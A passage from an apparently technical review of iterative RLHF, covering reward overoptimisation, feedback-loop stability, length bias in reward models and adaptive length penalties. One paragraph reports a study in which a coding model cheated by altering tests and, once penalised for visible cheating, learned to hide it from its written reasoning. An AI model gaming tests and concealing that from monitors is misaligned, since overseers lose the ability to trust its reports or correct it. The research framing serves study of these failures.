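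The experiment varied three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest true scores |
| Which reward model to optimise | Latest; average or lowest score across all rounds' models; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70M; combined scores did much better at 160M |
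| Where the policy starts | Original policy; previous round's policy; a blend | The original was the most robust |

Pooling helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as either of the other options, and Wolf and colleagues point out that more data is already known to reduce overoptimisation. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so old comparisons may help mainly by increasing the amount of data. But in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which alternates policy and reward-model updates, a reward model got slightly worse when it was trained only on new comparisons between policies, with the old data discarded.

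Combining reward models from several rounds helped little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data. Combining the models requires every old reward model to score each answer during training.

The starting point mattered because overoptimised policies were hard to recover. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so PPO had fewer alternatives to reinforce. The blended start used parameters partway between those at the beginning and end of the previous round. Scores then improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but the worst seeds did not recover. A better reward model in a later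 round may therefore not undo a fault the policy has already learned. Restarting from the original policy avoids this, but it discards the previous round's training and limits how far the policy can improve.

The conditions for these results were favourable because the simulated rater never changed. Its standard was a stable signal in Hardt's sense, which can help regularised retraining settle. Human raters may tire, change their minds or learn to distrust a style they have seen too often. When a model judges its own answers, the standard can change with the policy.

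Wolf and colleagues' study covers the loop of judging, retraining and training again, but they did not track individual biases. The true score could have risen while padding fell and overconfidence grew, and their measurements would not have shown the two changes separately. If the 7-billion-parameter model favours long answers, the experiment counts extra padding as an improvement. They also capped answers at 256 new tokens, which left little room for verbosity to grow.

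### Small changes in scores, large changes in answers

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe their loop as a case of performative prediction. The reward model is the model being retrained, and its distribution map gives the answers written by a policy trained against it. (This works most neatly when the policy restarts from the original each time. Otherwise its answers also depend on earlier reward models.)

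They conclude that the convergence theorem does not guarantee that the loop will settle. The theorem's limit on sensitivity generally doesn't hold here, because optimisation can turn a slight change in scores into a very different policy. They did not measure how strongly their policies responded to such changes. The loop need not diverge without the guarantee, and theirs improved over four rounds.

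*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses where such jumps come from. Suppose two answers tie for the highest score, and the policy gives each a probability of 50%. Any bonus for one of them, however small, makes it the only best answer, so a policy that maximises the score then gives it a probability of 100%. Xu proves that the optimal policy can jump wherever two or more actions, but finitely many, tie for best (for a language model, an action is the choice of the next token). If the best action is unique, and stays unique under all small changes to the reward, the optimal policy changes continuously.

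If several correct answers have the same score, even a tiny length penalty of λ per token gives the shortest one the highest score. In this idealised case, only the sign of λ matters, so the overseer cannot get a moderate reduction in length by choosing a moderate λ.

Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions, removes the jump. If α is the weight on the bonus and γ is the discount on future rewards, changing the reward by at most Δ shifts the policy's probabilities at any step by at most Δ/(2α(1 − γ)) in total variation distance. However, the bonus also makes the policy sometimes choose actions it scores as slightly worse.

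The KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect, but it can be too weak to matter. If the original policy writes two answers equally often and one scores 0.001 points higher, the best policy with β = 1 gives that answer a probability of 50.025%. With β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, the probability is 99.995%. PPO may stop well short of the best policy, but at this setting a very small change in reward can make the best policy switch almost entirely from one answer to the other.

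The straight-line reward model from earlier shows what a steep response does over several rounds. Suppose that the original policy's lengths follow a bell curve around 200 tokens, that quality falls with the square of the distance from 300, and that the fitted slope matches the true slope at the current average length. If every round restarts from the original policy, then

next average length = 200 + c × (300 − current average length),

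where c is inversely proportional to β. When the reward model learns from all rounds pooled, the average over all past rounds replaces the current average.

| c | Comparisons used | Average length, round by round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Latest round | 200, 250, 225, 237.5, 231.3 | Settles near 233 |
| 1.5 | Latest round | 200, 350, 125, 462.5 | Swings grow |
| 1.5 | All rounds pooled | 200, 350, 237.5, 256.3, 258.6 | Settles at 260 |

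Here c plays the same role as the response strength k, and a weaker KL penalty makes it larger. Pooling steadies the loop, as averaging past measurements did for surplus tokens, and this may be a benefit in addition to the extra data. The loop also settles at an average of 260 tokens, the same as a perfect reward model would give under the same KL penalty, so the remaining 40 tokens come from the penalty and not from errors in the reward model's scores.

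Real loops may lack such a resting point if the policy's answers jump. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps are common when people act on a prediction only once it passes a threshold. Their guarantee for a random mixture of past models still holds, but according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models the developer must deploy to get it grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Four rounds may be far too few for that guarantee to be useful.

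Xu's proofs describe the best possible policy, which a training algorithm may never reach. To connect the proofs with practice, Xu mostly reinterprets other researchers' results. In one, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by altering the tests. When the reward also penalised cheating that showed up in the model's written reasoning, the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu interprets this as a jump from one high-scoring strategy to another, but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. In another, human evaluators' ratings of a model rose by 9.4 points after RLHF while its measured correctness fell by 1.8. This could also be a jump, but a gradual drift would produce the same two numbers.

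Xu also ran a more direct experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Either slightly changing the safety reward model or removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data shifted results considerably across several safety and values benchmarks. This is evidence that policies can be very sensitive to the reward, but comparing finished models cannot distinguish a true discontinuity from a steep, continuous response.

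### When the better answers carry the bias

The policy writes the answers that raters compare, so it influences what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a failure in which the policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error. Even accurate labels may not expose the error. In the paper's small simulations, this collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

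They propose using the changes in the reward model's preferences at its latest update to estimate which answers it overrates, then giving those answers less credit. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a judge model preferred this method's answers on 242 prompts and those from ordinary training on 201, with 374 ties. Like the convergence theorem, their derivation assumes a strongly convex loss.

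Raters can teach the reward model a bias even when they dislike it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately odd bias, overuse of the word "AI". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either good answers that kept mentioning AI or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst for each prompt became a training pair.

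In 41.2% of pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the worse one did. Twenty human raters, working on 1,000 prompts, produced a similar split of 36.1% to 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4% of the time when the content was similar. But the recorded choices did not include reasons, and the reward model learned to reward the word along with quality. It scored the version mentioning AI higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. PPO and DPO both then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

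Hahm and colleagues varied the quality gap to check that it was the cause. When the answers mentioning AI were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 answers still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. The biased comparisons also affected models without the planted habit, though less strongly. PPO with reward models trained on those comparisons raised the share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

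Use of the word can increase even when the reward model is not biased toward it. In matched pairs, four independent reward models scored answers without the word higher, yet best-of-n selection with any of them still increased its use, because the answers containing it were better. Under PPO, two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the share of answers containing the word to 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the initial model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, every answer came to contain the word, and the policy won more than 90% of the time.

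Hahm and colleagues then tested whether repeated retraining would remove the bias. They pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the initial policy each time, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Each new round added pairs of answers that the previous round's best policy gave to 2,560 more prompts.

| Round | Only better answer mentions AI | Both do | Neither does | Only worse answer does |
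|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but by then quality was also improving more slowly.

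The falling percentages in the table make the correction look more active than it was. With one pair per prompt, they imply that pairs favouring the word rose from about 2,100 to about 2,600, while pairs counting against it stayed at about six. The bias weakened because pairs in which both answers mentioned AI diluted the rest. Such pairs contain little information about whether the word is a fault. An implicit correction needs comparisons between answers with and without the fault, and a policy that has fully adopted the fault no longer produces them.

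Unlike Wolf and colleagues' study, this experiment follows a named bias through five rounds of judging, retraining and training. But the link between the bias and quality was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces similar links. Length could plausibly be linked to quality in this way, since longer answers often contain more useful information as well as more padding. If raters chose longer answers for the information, the next reward model would learn to reward the padding too.

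## Length penalties across rounds of preference training

A policy can do well in preference tests after training on length alone. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which scores an answer only by how close its length is to a target L. On each of three datasets, they set L above the starting model's average length and trained a policy with PPO. Language-model judges then compared the policy's answers with the starting model's, and the table gives the policy's win rates.

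| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO on length alone | Longest of 8 starting-model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Even if the judges favour long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight starting-model answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. A length penalty may therefore remove useful detail along with padding.

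DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it also lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary set. The DPO policies wrote answers that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the training data.

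The cause was the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. An overseer who checked only the preference data would have found almost no length bias to correct.

### Deriving the penalty for DPO

To add a length penalty to DPO, Park and colleagues start from the reward r(y) − α|y|, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and α is the penalty per token (λ/100 in the notation of Lamparth and colleagues). The best policy is then

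p(y) = p₀(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β) / Z.

Solving for the raters' reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + α|y| + β log Z.

As in ordinary DPO, Z cancels, and the loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

−log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)) + α(|w| − |l|)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The plus sign before α penalizes length, even though a longer preferred answer makes the last term positive and lowers the loss. For example, let w have 300 tokens and l have 100, with α = 0.01, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities. The length term is then 0.01 × 200 = 2. If raters would choose w 73% of the time, the whole expression inside σ must equal 1. The policy's part must therefore be 1 − 2 = −1, which gives w a probability of 27% against l.

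Subtracting the penalty directly gives the same answer. It takes three points from w and one from l, which turns w's one-point lead into a one-point deficit. The probability of w would be 73% without a penalty and 95% with a minus sign in the loss.

Real datasets rarely contain repeated judgements of the same pair. With a single recorded choice, training still pushes towards w, but less strongly than in ordinary DPO. The push is proportional to 1 minus the value of σ, which at the start of training is 50% in ordinary DPO and 12% here. If raters had preferred the short answer, it would be 88%. Short winners therefore count about seven times as much as long ones in this example, and this difference is how the policy learns to be brief.

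In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept average length only slightly above the starting model's. Raising β also shortens answers, but at the same average length, the penalised policies beat those with a high β by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries when GPT-4 compared their answers. Each experiment used a single round of training on fixed data.

### Three rounds with the same penalty

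*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss over several rounds to a 7-billion-parameter model. Round one used existing answers from a preference dataset and no length penalty. In rounds two and three, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on those choices.

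They tested each policy against GPT-4 Preview on *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions. They report both the ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) designed the second measure in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

| Policy | Penalty per token | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
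|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 | 0 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2 | 0.02 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3 | 0.02 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, never penalised | 0 | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the last length-controlled rate as 12%, which is actually the gap between the two rates in that row.)

Liu and colleagues give no unit for the lengths, but they are almost certainly in characters. The length of 2,049 for GPT-4 Preview matches the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and AlpacaEval's software measures length differences in characters. At a typical 4.3 characters per token, GPT-4 Preview's answers average about 475 tokens and the unpenalised policy's about 1,300. The penalty in the loss, however, applies per token.

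The coefficient α stayed at 0.02 in both penalised rounds, but the penalty's effect could still change because Liu and colleagues chose β again in each round from 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The formula for the best policy divides the penalty by β, so the same α can shift the policy's log-probabilities ten times as far when β is 0.01 as when it is 0.1.

Each round also began from the previous policy and used it as p₀. In the idealised formula, the penalties from successive rounds therefore add up, and so do the reward model's points for length. Answers grow every round if the reward model gives more than α for each extra token, shrink if it gives less, and stay the same length only if the two roughly balance. The steady length near 2,000 characters suggests a rough balance, but two penalised rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift.

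Shortening the answers may have reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 73.7% after round one to 66.4% and then 65.8% in the penalised rounds. Liu and colleagues do not report the unpenalised policy's accuracy, so repeated preference training may have caused the drop instead. They also did not measure stated confidence, which a length penalty can raise.

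### Reward models that mark down long answers

Liu and colleagues used the same reward model throughout. Developers also release new ones, and in a mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, several newer models with curated training data gave lower scores to long answers. To build the test, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and selected one correct and one incorrect attempt. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is concise or padded.

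| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | After repair (concise / padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% / 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% / 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% / 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% / 69.8% |

Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points. Some of that drop may come from a reasonable penalty on tedious writing, but tedium is a poor reason to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

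Their correction edits the hidden state, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. They average the hidden states of padded correct answers and subtract the average for concise ones, which gives a direction that represents length. They then remove the part of each new hidden state that lies along that direction before the model computes the score. The overseer doesn't have to know whether the reward model scores long answers too high or too low, since the same operation lowered DeBERTa's scores for long answers and raised the newer models' scores for them. The correction can't add ability, though. Without its length bias, DeBERTa was no better than chance at recognising correct solutions.

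The newer models' bias against length does not appear everywhere. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark of safety, reasoning and chat, all four models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. This may be because longer answers there are better. But a developer who saw only these correlations might add a length penalty and make the failure in mathematics worse.

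Curating data can plausibly produce this kind of reversal. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then retrained their reward models. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

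Adjusting scores after training can overshoot too. Fein and colleagues took the published length correction, which had looked successful across all answers, and applied it to 64 candidate answers for each of 512 open-ended prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlations between the three Skywork models' scores and answer length went from 0.13, 0.07 and 0.09 to −0.07, −0.14 and −0.23. Only the correction changed, so this is cleaner evidence of overshoot than a comparison of old and new reward models.

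On GSM8K, the same method erred in the opposite direction. The four newer models' correlations began near zero and rose to between 0.07 and 0.15. One likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. A correction fitted across all problems could wrongly treat this pattern as a bias against length and add points to longer solutions.

Overcorrection matters most where people want a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

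### Where a straight line goes wrong

A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token inflates the score by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the relation between length and score in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. In their reward model, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes fell slightly.

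Suppose, to take simple numbers, that an answer gains 0.01 undeserved points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing more after that.

| Answer length | Undeserved points | Left after a penalty of 0.005 per token | Left after a penalty of 0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 300 tokens | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Under the smaller penalty, padding an answer from 50 to 100 tokens still raises its score, but extending it from 100 to 300 lowers the score by a point, even if the reader needs the detail. The larger penalty cancels the bias exactly for short answers but subtracts two points too many from the 300-token answer. The correction can therefore go out of date even if the reward model never changes. An overseer who measures the bias on short answers will choose 0.01 per token, which overcorrects once training or a new mix of prompts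 produces longer answers.

Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network that predicts its score from length alone. In the last stage, they alternate between training the two every eight steps, so they measure and correct the bias repeatedly while training one reward model. The reward model learns to match human choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, and the small network then learns whatever relation between score and length remains. Turning off the repeated measurement lowered the length-controlled win rate from 72.6% to 71.2% when the reward model picked the best of eight answers.

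The correction made the reward model's accuracy more even. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on test pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected model's choices wrote 174 tokens on average, compared with 254 when the reward model was uncorrected and 227 when it had a linear length penalty.

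Much of this benefit did not depend on the curve. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line but kept the rest of the method, the length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point, to 71.7%. A polynomial curve did worse, at 67.1%. Their training answers were mostly short, so the curve may flatten at a different point for other reward models and tasks.

Flexible curves can behave erratically at lengths outside their training data. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, therefore combines a learned bias estimate with a linear length penalty. The penalty still discourages extreme length where the learned estimate is unreliable.

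### Overshoot is not yet oscillation

Researchers would have to follow one training programme through several revisions of its overseer's correction to observe oscillation. Fein and colleagues compared reward models from different developers, with different base models and training data, and DeBERTa is not an earlier version of any of the others. Even the three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline, lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points to padding. The difference between the older and newer models suggests that developers overcorrected, but it gives no reason to expect the next generation to swing back.

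Liu and colleagues followed one training programme, in which average response length fell by 120 characters in round two and rose by 107 in round three. Hardt's ratio of successive changes would give a response strength of 0.89. But the ratio assumes that the overseer reset the correction to each newly measured bias, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same α both times. The first change also coincided with a switch from existing answers to the policy's own. Changes this small could be ordinary variation between training runs.

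*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes overshoot within one training programme in which the length reward never changed. A correct answer scored 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer to the same prompt and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong answer scored 0. As in GRPO, training used each answer's score relative to its group's average.

When half the answers in a group are correct, the average is about 0.375, so a long correct answer still gains. Once more than two-thirds are correct (11 in a group of 16), the average exceeds 0.5 and training starts to suppress long correct answers, even when their reasoning is sound. The policy's improvement thus turned a mild preference for brevity into a penalty on long correct answers. To prevent this, *Think Twice* replaces any negative training signal for a correct answer with zero, while still reinforcing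 the short correct ones.

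## Length penalties adjusted at every training step

In preference training, developers can revise a length penalty once per round, but with reasoning models they can revise it after every batch of answers. These models write out their working before they answer, and training rewards them mainly for getting the final answer right. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Unlike length bias in preference data, this verbosity can arise even if nobody prefers long answers. It is still expensive, and *Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) notes that reasoning models can use thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3.

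The simplest remedy is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract λ for each token. If λ is 0.0001, cutting 500 tokens raises the reward by 0.05. Early in training, those tokens may be repeated checks that the model can drop without losing accuracy. Later, the same cut may remove steps the model needs and lower its chance of being right by 4 percentage points. That loses only 0.04 of expected reward, so the cut still increases the total.

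On this account, training should stop shortening answers once the reward lost through lower accuracy exceeds the reward gained by saving tokens. In practice, it can continue well past that point. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a fixed penalty of about 0.00004 per token and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy started at 88.8% with 5,553 tokens per answer. After 400 steps it was 86.8% with 3,279 tokens, a reasonable trade. After 1,200 steps it was 68.0% with 561 tokens. Between those two points, saving about 2,700 tokens added only 0.10 to the reward, while the drop in accuracy took away 0.19, so the policy was worse than at step 400 even by its own reward.

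Lee and colleagues blame the training algorithm, GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness mostly determines the result. When every answer is wrong, the scores differ only because of length. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens score −0.037 and −0.040 under this penalty, but GRPO turns those scores into +1 and −1, as if the shorter answer had been right. The size of λ cancels out in the division, so in such groups even a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one.

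Removing the penalty from wrong answers helped, but not reliably. With a fixed bonus given only to short correct answers, one run finished at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens. A second run with the same reward and a different random seed collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is safe.

### Letting accuracy set the penalty

Su and Cardie keep the simple reward but change λ after each training step:

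λ ← max(0, λ + η(accuracy − reference accuracy)).

The penalty rises while the model's accuracy is above a reference value and falls when it is below. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, was trained with GRPO on batches of 64 mathematics problems. The reference value was 0.62, the original model's accuracy on its first batch. Both λ and η started at 0.001.

If the first batch is 65% correct, the gap is 0.03 and λ rises by 0.001 × 0.03 to 0.00103. If accuracy then drops to 52%, the gap is −0.10 and λ falls by 0.0001 to 0.00093. About nine more batches at 52% would bring λ to zero.

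A penalty of 0.001 per token looks very large, because it penalises 1,000 tokens as much as a wrong answer. It did little harm at first, perhaps partly because wrong answers were about twice as long as correct ones, so favouring short answers would often have favoured correct ones too.

Accuracy mostly stayed above the reference for about 50 steps, and λ rose. Accuracy then fell below the reference more often, and λ dropped to around zero by step 100 and stayed there. Average length fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. On test problems, the final model used less than half as many tokens as the original and lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy. With a fixed penalty, both length and accuracy dropped sharply from about step 100. Su and Cardie do not give the size of that penalty, so a smaller one might have worked for longer.

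Padding did not return here, although λ was close to zero for the last 300 steps. In the surplus-token example, it returned as soon as the overseer dropped the correction, because that policy responded only to the current λ. This model kept what it had learned under earlier penalties, and a reward for correctness alone did little to encourage longer outputs. Padding would probably have returned if the overseer had been a reward model that gave points for length.

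The same memory makes overshooting dangerous. Once λ reaches zero, the rule can do nothing more to restore lost accuracy, so recovery depends on the ordinary reward for correct answers.

### Three step sizes

Su and Cardie also varied η, starting from the same λ of 0.001. The second column below follows from their formula.

| Step size η | Steps to cut λ from 0.001 to zero when accuracy is 10 points too low | What happened |
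|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | λ fell too late, and the model collapsed |
| 0.001 | 10 | Length and accuracy settled |
| 0.01 | 1 | λ swung sharply, but length eventually settled |

The smallest step size failed because it left λ almost fixed, so the penalty kept damaging the model while λ slowly fell. Small steps had stabilized the surplus-token loop, but in that loop the policy could recover from any penalty.

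With the largest step, λ mostly followed noise. If the true accuracy is 62%, the measured accuracy of 64 answers has a typical error of 6 percentage points, which moves λ by 0.0006 when η is 0.01. The swings were fairly safe. The floor at zero meant that a run of bad batches could turn the penalty off but not make it negative, and a spike in λ that hurt accuracy soon reversed. Still, answers got shorter more slowly than with smaller steps.

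The size of λ relative to η determines how quickly the overseer can withdraw the penalty. Su and Cardie suggest setting the starting λ equal to η, so that a 10-point drop in accuracy removes the penalty in about ten steps.

A bad reference can upset this balance later. With a reference of 0.7, λ reached zero within ten steps and answers stayed fairly long. With 0.5, λ kept rising until about step 120. By then it was too large to remove in time with the same step size, and the model collapsed. These references are 8 and 12 points away from 0.62, and a single batch of 64 answers could plausibly produce errors that large.

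Lee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adjusting their length bonus by percentages. The bonus grows by 2% per step unless accuracy has dropped by at least 2 points over a 100-step window, in which case it shrinks by 5%. Repeated cuts halve the bonus in about 14 steps, however large it has become. Only correct answers can earn the bonus, and the length that earns it follows the recent average length of correct answers. The trained model nearly matched the original's overall accuracy (88.4% against 88.8%) with 62% fewer tokens. On the hardest problems, however, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a loss that an overseer watching only overall accuracy would have missed.

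### A price for exceeding a length target

A more general method starts from a constraint, such as "be as accurate as possible, with an average length of at most B tokens". A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a single objective:

average reward − λ × (average length/B − 1).

The policy is updated to raise this quantity, and λ is updated to enforce the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average length/B − 1)).

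The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". The multiplier rises while answers are too long on average and falls once they are short enough. Su and Cardie's rule is similar, but it adjusts the length penalty based on accuracy, so the developer chooses an acceptable accuracy instead of a length.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) used this method with a target of 4,000 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. λ started at 0.1 and η was 0.005. If answers average 9,000 tokens, they exceed the target by 125%, and λ rises by 0.005 × 1.25, from 0.1 to 0.10625. A 6,000-token answer, 50% over the target, then loses about 0.05 points.

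The formula above would also reward answers for being shorter than the target, which could teach the model to write almost nothing. LEASH therefore computes each answer's reward by penalising only the length above the target. The update to λ still counts short answers, so that λ can fall.

λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Average length fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target of 4,000. The multiplier kept answers from being too long, but nothing brought them back up to the target. Li, Ma and colleagues compared this adaptive penalty with a constant one fixed at the same starting value. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on four sets of competition problems, which need longer answers than the training problems.

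| Model and target | Original model | Constant penalty | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

The adaptive penalty did better with the first two targets and made almost no difference with the third. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the constant penalty gave slightly higher accuracy with the 12,000-token target (71.2% against 70.4%). The experiment tested only one constant value per target, so it can't show whether a better-chosen constant would have done as well.

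Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried several in *LACONIC*, using a similar method. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 1,000 tokens, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
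| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

This is stronger evidence for adapting the penalty. The adaptive penalty gave nearly the shortest answers and lost much less accuracy than the fixed penalty that shortened them as much. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the same model reached 50.3% accuracy using 2,462 tokens, compared with 51.1% using 5,176 before this training. An 8-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it scored 52.2%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary GRPO, and used 46% fewer tokens.

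LACONIC also caps λ at B/(maximum length − B). If the budget is 1,000 tokens and the maximum is 4,000, the longest possible answer is 300% over budget and the cap is one third. With a higher λ, a correct answer of that length would score below zero, and so below a short wrong answer.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues found their method much less sensitive to step size than Su and Cardie's. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, step sizes (η) from 0.001 to 0.01 all gave about 48% accuracy and 2,100 tokens. The narrower range they tested may partly explain this, but their design probably helped too. Their λ responds to length, which is less noisy than accuracy, and the method doesn't push answers within the budget to get shorter.

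Without that last protection, a different 1.5-billion-parameter model also earned a bonus for being under budget. Its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%, and its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. Because the answers were now far below the budget, λ fell and the model recovered. It finished at 37.2% accuracy on the benchmarks, about the same as with the protected version. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the collapse.

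### Why the multiplier swings, and how to damp it

Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that λ converges if its step size is small enough relative to how strongly the policy responds, a condition like the one for the surplus-token loop. The proof assumes that the policy adapts fully to each λ before the next update. In real training, the policy adapts gradually, and that delay can cause swings.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why penalties adjusted this way oscillate. The multiplier λ adds up past violations, a method called integral control. While answers are too long, λ keeps rising, even if they are already getting shorter. It therefore peaks just as length reaches the target, and the large penalty then pushes length well below it. λ falls only while answers are too short, and by the time it is low enough, length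 is already rising again.

In an invented example, ordinary training adds 60 tokens to the average answer at each step, and the penalty removes λ tokens. Answers start 100 tokens over target, and λ starts at 60. The integral rule adds a quarter of the current excess to λ before each step. The second rule also adds a proportional term, equal to half the current excess, for that step only.

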